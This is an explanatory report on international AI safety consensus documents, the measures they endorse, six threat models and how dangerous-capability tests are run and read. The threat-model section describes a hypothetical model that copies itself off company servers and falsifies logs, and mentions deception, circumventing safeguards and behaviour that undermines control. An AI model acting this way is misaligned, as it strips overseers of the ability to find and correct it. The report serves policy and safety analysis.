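# Safety measures that recur across international AI safety documents, and the threats they protect against

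## The documents and the threats they respond to

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. In the autumn of 2023, scientists and governments from several countries began issuing joint documents about the risks of the most capable systems. These consensus documents state shared findings, priorities or commitments on AI safety. The four main families are the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus, the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the declarations of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. They mostly cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer. The same few safety measures recur across them, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

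### Who wrote the documents and who stands behind them

The political texts came from the summits. The UK government hosted the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 and published its declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw danger in "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". They resolved to cooperate and to meet again, but took on no enforceable duties.

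The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three government texts in two days, all of them in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer and more specific Ministerial Statement. China signed none of the three. However, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai was one of 16 developers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies chiefly pledged to publish how they will handle severe risks. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*,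 welcomed the voluntary commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. The update note to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

A summit in Paris in February 2025 closed with another non-binding statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew by far the most endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations behind a "nonbinding agreement", including the United States and China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By then the subject of the summits had shifted. The text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact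 Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) covers seven themes, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI (access to computing, skills, science, energy efficiency), and has one short section on security. The number of endorsers is therefore a poor guide to how much they promised on safety.

The governments at Bletchley also started a scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, the first full edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, with guidance from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, each nominated someone to its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion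 over the content. They synthesise evidence published before December 2025 and make no specific policy recommendations. They add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that resulted from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and it was published on 8 May. According to Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a committee of eight scientists drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and earlier lists of research problems, sent it to all participants, and revised it over several rounds to capture points of broad agreement. It deliberately excludes research on AI policy. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated edition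 that July, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei who contributed in their individual capacities. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, state that the result is "not a policy document".

The IDAIS statements are recommendations from scientists to governments, and the earliest predates the first summit by a day. Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023. Further dialogues took place in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025), and IDAIS announced a fifth for early 2026. Each of the four ended in a statement that individuals signed by name. Most signatories are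 academics, but a few work at companies, such as the chief executive of Zhipu AI, who signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. The series is run by the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

Diplomats call meetings of this type track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people from different countries who have no authority to negotiate. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on the literature about track II diplomacy to advise organisers of AI safety dialogues, and Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum. Such talks have influence through personal access. In Beijing and again in Shanghai, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials, and in Venice they presented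 it to a group of policymakers. The status of the resulting texts is easy to misread. No government signed the Venice text, but AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, labels it as "enacted" by a multinational initiative in its entry *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

The same people appear in several of these lists, so agreement between the documents carries less weight than it would if they were independent. Bengio chairs the Report, sat on the committees behind both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and signed all four IDAIS statements. Russell also sat on those committees and signed all four statements, and he is a senior adviser to the Report. Mindermann advised the Report's chair and coordinated the writing of both Singapore texts. When the Report, the Singapore Consensus and an IDAIS statement all mention a measure, that is probably closer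 to one and a half independent opinions than to three. Their agreement still carries some weight because the circle includes people from competing companies and from both China and the United States. The governments at the summits are more independent of that circle, but the texts they negotiated are the most loosely worded.

### Endorsing, prioritising and describing

A document can describe a safety measure, make it a research priority, or endorse it. Suppose the measure is an emergency switch that cuts power to a data centre if an AI system in it misbehaves. An evidence review might report that two countries require such switches and that the switches failed in half of all drills, which is a rather unfavourable description. A research agenda might prioritise the switch by listing as an urgent problem how to build one that a capable AI system cannot disable. Of these three examples, only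 a ministerial declaration that every large data centre should have a switch would endorse the measure, by claiming that it ought to exist.

Prioritising is the easiest to mistake for support. Scientists who ask for more work on a measure probably think it could be valuable but does not work well enough yet, so a prominent place in a research agenda is often evidence that a measure is immature. One exception is the protection of children from AI-generated abuse material, which Casper and Mindermann include among their priorities even though they judge the science comparatively mature and see adoption as the main obstacle.

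The documents also differ in how strongly they endorse measures, as their verbs show. The governments at Bletchley "resolve" to cooperate among themselves but only "encourage" developers to be transparent. In Seoul the ministers "recognize" a role for themselves and "plan" to do certain things. In New Delhi the participants mostly "take note of" voluntary frameworks, a phrase that in diplomatic usage acknowledges a text without approving it. It also matters who would have to act. The IDAIS signatories can make bold recommendations because they are asking governments and developers to act, which would require little of most of the signatories themselves. A company that pledges to hold back its own model gives up more, if it keeps the pledge.

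These distinctions fit individual sentences better than whole documents. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, but one of their headings states that layering several approaches makes risk management more robust, which is close to advice. In a foreword to the same volume, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praises "practical approaches" and writes that gaps in risk management must be addressed. Casper and Mindermann add a note that translates their research areas into policy domains. A companion report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) sets out ten principles for managing them, which are much closer to endorsement than anything in the agenda itself.

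### Six threat models

How well a safety measure works depends on the threat it is meant to stop. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and where someone could intervene. The steps matter most because a measure can only work by blocking one of them. Six threat models cover most of the concerns in these documents, along with some threats that the documents barely mention.

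Deliberate misuse is the use of AI to cause harm on purpose. Suppose a small group wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Its members ask an AI model for help, rephrase the requests it refuses, split the work into innocent-looking pieces, and order the genetic material they need. The developer could stop them through the model's refusals or by noticing the pattern of requests, and the company that sells the DNA could stop them when they place the order.

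In an accident, an AI system causes harm because it malfunctions or is unreliable, without bad intent from anyone. For example, a hospital's AI agent might invent a test result, file it in a patient's record and trigger the wrong treatment before any doctor has looked. Bengio and colleagues say that agents in general increase the risk because they act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in.

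Active loss of control means that an AI system works against human oversight and humans cannot regain control. For example, a model that manages a developer's servers might copy itself to machines outside the company and falsify the logs, so that by the time engineers notice, there are copies they can't find. The ministers in Seoul named these elements, including deception, circumventing safeguards and replicating without human approval. Bengio and colleagues judged, based on evidence up to 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning sign, which is compatible with the earlier judgement but more worrying.

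Gradual loss of control happens when people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer steer outcomes. It can happen even if the AI never disobeys. A ministry might let an AI system draft its regulations, later let it choose among the drafts, and later still let it assess whether the regulations worked. Each step saves money and looks reasonable, but after fifteen years nobody on the staff could do the job or tell whether the system does it well.

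Runaway AI research happens inside a developer, when AI systems speed up AI development so much that overseers can't respond in time. A company could use thousands of copies of its best model to develop the next one, which would then do the same work better, while the safety team is still testing the version from two months ago. Casper and Mindermann report that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work.

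The last threat model is concentration of power, in which those who control advanced AI use it to gain power that others cannot check. For example, a head of government might replace the officers and officials who could refuse an illegal order with AI systems that never refuse one. Here the AI does exactly what its owner wants, whereas in the pathogen example a refusal by the model could interrupt the plan. When the Seoul ministers wrote about help with chemical and biological weapons, they referred to "non-state actors", which excludes governments.

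One of these threats can lead to another. Runaway research could end in active loss of control, or in concentration of power if a few executives keep hold of the result. Bengio and colleagues group the risks more broadly into malicious use, malfunctions of the AI itself, and systemic risks from the wide deployment of AI across society. The six threat models do not all fit neatly into these categories.

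| Threat model | Nearest place in the division of Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Accident | Malfunctions: reliability |
| Active loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control |
| Gradual loss of control | Systemic risks: human autonomy, which is only a partial match |
| Runaway AI research | No category; AI that speeds up AI research comes up as one way progress could accelerate |
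| Concentration of power | No category; Vaishnaw's foreword mentions it |

The mismatch also goes the other way. Bengio and colleagues count labour market effects as a systemic risk, but none of the six threat models is about jobs. A measure can therefore address both malicious use and malfunctions, and look fairly comprehensive, while doing nothing about the bottom half of the table.

### Prevents, informs, misses

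Three grades describe how well a measure covers a threat: prevents, informs and misses. A measure prevents if it can stop the harm itself, as a sprinkler can with a fire, even when nobody is home. It informs if it can only alert someone who must then act, as a smoke alarm does. It misses if it does nothing against the threat, as a smoke alarm does nothing against a burst pipe.

Each grade applies to one measure against one threat, so the same measure can earn different grades against different threats. The grade describes the kind of effect a measure has, not how often it succeeds. A sprinkler with a rusted valve still counts as prevention, even though it works badly. A good alarm saves the house only if the person who hears it is close enough to respond, is willing to get up, and has an extinguisher. If an engineer wires the alarm to the sprinkler, the two together count as prevention. The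 equivalent for AI is a rule that ties a warning to a required action, and it works only if someone makes sure that the action follows.

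## Which measures appear in which documents

Six safety measures recur in the consensus documents. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent. Risk thresholds are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must take a stated action, and red lines are thresholds that no one may cross. A developer can publish a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it does at each threshold, or a government can require developers to register their largest models and training runs. Incident reporting means notifying an authority or other developers of harms and near misses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Verification of agreements means checking that another party keeps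 a commitment, for example by inspecting a data centre.

### The coding rule

Each cell in the table below has one code, based on the document's strongest sentence about the measure. The codes are *endorsed*, *priority* (short for research priority), *described*, and *absent* if none of the other three applies. Both a promise to adopt a measure and a request that someone else adopt it count as endorsements.

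Each measure is coded by what it does, whatever name the document uses. Vague appeals for transparency or best practice don't count, because including them would give nearly every document nearly every code. Text in forewords and companion volumes doesn't count either.

For the six documents marked with an asterisk, the table records only the measures that are clearly present. A dash in those rows means the measure may or may not be present, so the totals in the bottom rows are minimums.

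| Document | Capability evaluations | Thresholds and red lines | Frameworks or registration | Incident reporting | Safety cases | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford, Oct 2023* | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | – | – |
| Bletchley, Nov 2023* | endorsed | – | endorsed | – | – | – |
| IDAIS-Beijing, Mar 2024* | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | – | – | endorsed |
| Seoul, with the company commitments, May 2024* | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | – | – | – |
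| IDAIS-Venice, Sept 2024 | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | priority |
| Paris, Feb 2025* | – | – | described | – | – | – |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | priority | priority | priority | priority | priority | priority |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025* | endorsed | endorsed | – | – | endorsed | endorsed |
| *International AI Safety Report*, Feb 2026 | described | described | described | described | described | described |
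| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | priority | priority | priority | priority | priority | priority |
| **Rows with any mention** | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **Rows with an endorsement** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Signatories endorse testing most often, followed closely by thresholds and the combined category of frameworks or registration. Incident reporting, safety cases and verification have far fewer endorsements, with two each.

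The summits account for much of that drop. Governments endorsed testing at Bletchley, and in Seoul governments and companies between them endorsed testing, thresholds and published frameworks. The table lists no government endorsement of the remaining measures. A company can run tests, choose thresholds and publish a framework largely on its own, but incident reporting needs an office to receive the reports, safety cases need regulators who can judge the argument, and verification needs inspectors whom a rival government is willing to let in. Governments would have to pay for most of this, which is probably part of why they left these measures out.

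None of the three documents from 2026 endorses any of the six measures. This doesn't necessarily mean support has fallen, because two of them were unlikely to contain endorsements. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. Only in the New Delhi text could governments have endorsed a measure, and they did not. New endorsements would most likely appear in a statement from the fifth dialogue, which IDAIS announced for early 2026. The table doesn't include such a statement, and its newest IDAIS text is from Shanghai.

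### The hard cells

Verification in the Venice statement was the hardest to classify. In the full text that AGORA reproduces, the scientists ask governments and philanthropists to fund research into methods for checking safety claims, and write that states "could" later use such methods on one another. The coding rule counts this as a research priority. They also call for immediate independent audits of developers, but this report counts an audit of whether a model is safe as evaluation. Six months earlier in Beijing, many of the same people had asked that access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, which counts as endorsing verification.

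The column for frameworks or registration combines two rather different measures, and governments and scientists are split between them. The companies in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. The governments at Bletchley encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, which is about the weakest wording in the table that still counts as an endorsement. In Paris, the governments only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. In Oxford, Beijing and Venice, the IDAIS signatories demanded registration. Two of the column's five endorsements are therefore for publishing and three are for registration. Anyone can read a published framework, but it contains only what the company chose to write. A register gives a government a list of models that it would otherwise not know about.

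Neither Singapore text calls for registration, though the second comes fairly close. Tegmark and colleagues treat assessing developers' risk-management frameworks as an open problem and point out that researchers can't do it well while developers reveal so little about how they manage risks. Casper and Mindermann add a new priority, secure infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when a developer's internal use of its own model crosses a regulatory threshold. Such a system would serve some of the purposes of a register.

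Coding safety cases as "priority" in both Singapore texts is generous. The texts call for structured risk assessments so that a developer can combine its evidence into a safety case, and they present several other techniques, such as monitoring, as ingredients of one. But they don't treat the safety case as a research problem in its own right. A stricter reader would code both as "described", which would leave the number of endorsements unchanged.

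The *International AI Safety Report* notes that red lines are hard to agree on and enforce, and that no standardised external audits exist to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Its entry on verification is the least detailed of the six. It describes monitoring built into hardware, which can confirm what computations someone is running but can't detect every kind of threat and sometimes needs specialised equipment. States could use this monitoring to check compliance with an agreement, but a cloud company could also use it simply to see what its customers are doing.

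Two documents have a dash under incident reporting because they mention monitoring but not reporting. The scientists in Shanghai asked developers to monitor their models after deployment, and the leaders in Seoul listed the monitoring of safety incidents among possible joint steps. Monitoring helps a developer notice an incident but doesn't oblige it to tell anyone.

One cell for New Delhi is debatable. The governments recognised a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared platform with tools, benchmarks (standardised tests) and best practices. The cell stays at "absent" because the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade does not connect the benchmarks to dangerous capabilities. The host government was certainly familiar with the measures. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, its technology minister praised model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds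 and "if-then" commitments (promises to take a set action once a model crosses a threshold).

Classifying these cells differently would change the totals slightly. If the Venice text counted as an endorsement of verification and the Bletchley text no longer counted for frameworks, the columns would have 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 3 endorsements from left to right. The gap between the left and right halves of the table would narrow but remain. Splitting frameworks and registration into separate columns would matter more, because neither would then have more than three endorsements, and only testing and thresholds would stand out.

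### The list in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

In their note for policymakers in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann sort research priorities into seven areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. They also name five directions that "cut across every area above": agreed risk thresholds, secure evaluation infrastructure for third parties, organisational safety, shared incident reporting, and hardware-enabled mechanisms. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into computing hardware that can attest what is being run, where and at what scale.

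| Recurring direction in Singapore 2026 | Nearest of the six measures | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed risk thresholds | Thresholds and red lines | Close |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Capability evaluations | Partial: concerns who can test, and how safely |
| Organisational safety | Frameworks or registration | Loose |
| Shared incident reporting | Incident reporting | Close |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Verification | Partial: one tool among several |
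| No counterpart | Safety cases | – |

Secure evaluation infrastructure would let outside testers examine a model without getting access to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior and that a competitor would want to steal. Ideally, the developer also wouldn't learn which tests the outsiders ran, so it couldn't prepare the model for those tests. This infrastructure is meant to make testing trustworthy, but a developer could run many evaluations without it.

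Organisational safety, which concerns whether a company notices a problem, reports it to its leadership and acts on it, fits this comparison least well. A published framework may describe this process in detail even if the people responsible are too busy with other work, such as a product launch, to carry it out. Casper and Mindermann write that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in the AI industry, and that some companies recently revised their frameworks when models had crossed earlier thresholds or new rules took effect.

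The seven lists of priorities only partly support the claim that these five directions cut across every area. Thresholds or red lines appear in two lists (biological and chemical security, and loss of control), and incident reporting appears in two others (cyber misuse and mental health). Secure access for outside evaluators and internal processes for raising concerns appear in one each, and hardware-enabled mechanisms are not named in any. By contrast, some form of testing appears in every list except child safety.

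The shared items may come at the end simply to avoid repeating them seven times. Testing probably stayed in the individual lists because the tests have little in common. Testing whether a model can break into a server doesn't show whether it can guide someone through a virology protocol, and neither test would reveal that a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user's delusions. So the many entries in the evaluations column of the first table show agreement that developers should test, but much less agreement about what they should test for.

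### How many independent opinions

Seven of the eleven rows (the four IDAIS statements, the two Singapore texts and the *International AI Safety Report*) come from overlapping groups of people, so the table represents fewer than eleven separate judgements. Bengio and Russell are the most visible members. Others include Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University; Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute; Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize; and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song.

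| Person | IDAIS statements signed | Singapore committees | Role in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | All four | 2025 and 2026 | Chair |
| Stuart Russell | All four | 2025 and 2026 | Senior adviser |
| Andrew Yao | All four | 2026 | Senior adviser |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai | 2025 and 2026 | Senior adviser |
| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | 2025 and 2026 | – |
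| Geoffrey Hinton | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | – | Senior adviser |
| Max Tegmark | Oxford, Shanghai | 2025 and 2026 | – |
| Dawn Song | Oxford, Beijing | 2025 and 2026 | – |

The overlap is uneven. IDAIS names Zhang among the participants, for example, but he is not among the signatories of the Venice statement. Still, six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee and eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 committee have signed at least one IDAIS statement. The drafters overlap too. Stephen Casper was in the Report's writing group and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text. Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers, is among the contributors whom Casper and Mindermann list.

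The documents also draw on one another. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Tegmark and colleagues open each of their three main chapters with a pointer to the matching chapter of the first *International AI Safety Report*. In the second Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the research literature discusses ecosystem monitoring, which means keeping track of chips, models and usage across the whole AI sector, and they cite the Singapore Consensus. The citation is proper, but Tegmark and colleagues compiled the Consensus partly from the first Report. Someone counting mentions would therefore find three documents in agreement, although they mostly share one line of thought.

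Counting two groups makes more sense than counting eleven documents. The scientists' circle endorses or studies all six measures. The governments and companies at the summits endorsed only testing, thresholds and published frameworks. The agreement between the two groups on those three measures is the best-supported part of the table, but the groups are not fully separate, since the governments at Bletchley commissioned the Report.

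Overlap like this happens in any small field. Reports on earthquake safety would probably feature the same dozen seismologists, and few people would distrust their advice on building codes for that reason. The Singapore committees also had members from outside the IDAIS circle, including the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The other participants also commented on the drafts, but people who comment on a finished draft are more likely to improve a paragraph than to question whether a chapter is needed, so the choice of topics probably still reflects the views of a handful of people.

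### Texts with other authors

If the measures are good ideas, people outside the circle should arrive at some of them too, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is one test of this. The Chinese government released the plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. The plan calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, management by category and tier, and sharing of information about threats. The first corresponds to evaluations, the second loosely to thresholds, and the third partly to incident reporting. The plan covers much besides safety, and its safety passages are about as general as those of the summit texts.

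Other Chinese examples are less independent than they look. Bengio and colleagues mention safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated in December 2024 and updated in 2025. Two people with senior posts in that alliance, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and Hu also contributed to the 2026 Singapore text. The pledges came first, so the alliance may well have influenced IDAIS. Either way, the pledges are weak evidence that people reached the same conclusion independently.

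Laws are a stronger test, because legislators have to pass measures over opposition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the EU AI Act, covers evaluations, risk mitigation and serious incident reporting for the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some of the same people helped shape both, however. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed in Venice, co-led the expert group whose report Californian lawmakers drew on. Even so, officials and legislators who answer to other people made the final decisions, and companies could lobby against the measures.

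Under the voluntary reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, at least 20 developers have published how they identify and mitigate risks, which evaluation metrics they use and how they protect data, according to Bengio and colleagues. The process therefore combines testing with published frameworks, the same two measures that governments endorsed at Bletchley.

The United Nations has produced less to compare with the table. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is a forum for discussion and has no set list of measures. The first session is planned for July 2026. The UN's scientific panel covers a wider subject than the Report, including human rights, fairness and privacy, so if it wrote little about safety cases, that would probably reflect its remit more than its view of them.

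These outside texts change the ranking of the measures somewhat. Testing and published frameworks have strong support everywhere. Incident reporting has only two endorsements in the table and none from a summit, but it has much more support outside it, since California has written it into law and the EU has included it in the code that supports its own law. Safety cases have some support among developers. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Verification between states has the least outside support. None of these texts provides for one government to check on another, and the scientists who want such checks still list most of the necessary methods as research problems.

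## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Testing has the most endorsements of the six measures, and several of the others depend on it. A threshold is useless unless someone can measure whether a model has crossed it, and a safety case needs test results as evidence. Developers try to test for dangerous capabilities before release because they can hold back or change a model far more easily before anyone outside the company uses it.

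### From a harm to a release decision

An evaluation starts with a harm scenario. Suppose a criminal gang with money but no skilled hackers wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The testers work out which ability the gang lacks, in this case getting from one compromised office computer to the servers that hold the records. That takes dozens of steps and would keep an expert busy for days. If a model could do that part alone, the gang would no longer need the expert.

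Testers need substitute tasks to measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because they can't let it attack a real target such as a hospital. They could use exam questions about network security or small puzzles that each require one skill. They could also build a copy of a company network, known as a cyber range, and instruct the model to take it over. The cyber range is the most realistic of these tests and by far the most expensive to build.

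The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse requests like the gang's, but the testers can't tell from a refusal what the model could do for someone who got around it. So they use a version that doesn't refuse, connect it to the tools a hacker would have, give it plenty of computing power and let it try several times.

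Finally, the testers compare the result with a threshold that the developer set in advance, such as the model taking over the network in at least one run in five. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, postpone the release or cancel it. The developer's obligations to the public once a model crosses a threshold depend on its own framework or on the law.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lays out a scheme much like this one and adds tests at other points. Developers can test smaller models before a large training run to forecast what the large one will be able to do, and they can keep testing after release, when users find uses that nobody foresaw. The paper also separates capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Its rule of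 thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more computing time. A model's true ability on a task is its best result over every possible way of using it. Testers try only some of those ways, so the measured score is a lower bound on that ability. Casper and Mindermann conclude that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case.

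A model can be much more capable than tests show. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Testers can narrow this gap by removing refusals, adding tools or making small changes to the model's internal parameters, but Casper and Mindermann judge that established methods cannot estimate a model's worst case with high confidence.

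The lower bound on a model's capability applies only to the test task. That task may not resemble the real harm, so the test can overstate or understate the danger. A simulated network with no defenders is easier to attack than a bank, and a model that answers written virology questions very well may be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

Chance can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the model fails to take over the simulated network in all ten runs. Let p be the share of runs it would win if testers could repeat the test forever. The chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. At 95% confidence, ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten runs in about one set of tests out of twenty.

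| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |

The right-hand column matters most to the hospital, because an attacker needs only one success. It assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. This is often too pessimistic, since a failed break-in may alert the defenders, but it is more realistic where the attacker can practise in private. Extra runs only reduce the role of luck, so if the prompt is poor, even 299 runs will only measure precisely how the model performs with that prompt.

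### What the cyber ranges found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

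Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can succeed, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also capped each run at 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes) and found that performance was still improving at the cap. On another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial systems, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided almost no evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

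AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the older one had failed to do, and this makes real improvement more likely. A developer that tests one version and ships a later one may therefore be relying on outdated results.

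Neither range had active defenders or penalized models for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

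On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a true success rate below about 78%, at 95% confidence, so this result is much firmer than the one from April.

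AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right about the models' ability on this range, because human guidance or a bigger budget might have improved the results. But the results could also overstate how well the models would attack real companies. No security team, human or automated, was responding to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but an error in the network's configuration let them reach internal services without doing so.

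The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a tester could pay for 299 runs with about $50,000. Repeating a test is cheap compared with designing one, and testers are limited more by the supply of hard tests. GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview already succeed on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite. AISI says that when it lifts the suite's token limit, success rates get so high that it can no longer calculate how long a task the models can handle.

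### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone. With biological weapons, much of the worry is about what a person could do with the model's help. Uplift trials measure this by giving a model to some participants and not others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory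 virus. They received safety training and objectives but no protocols. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes in total were too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

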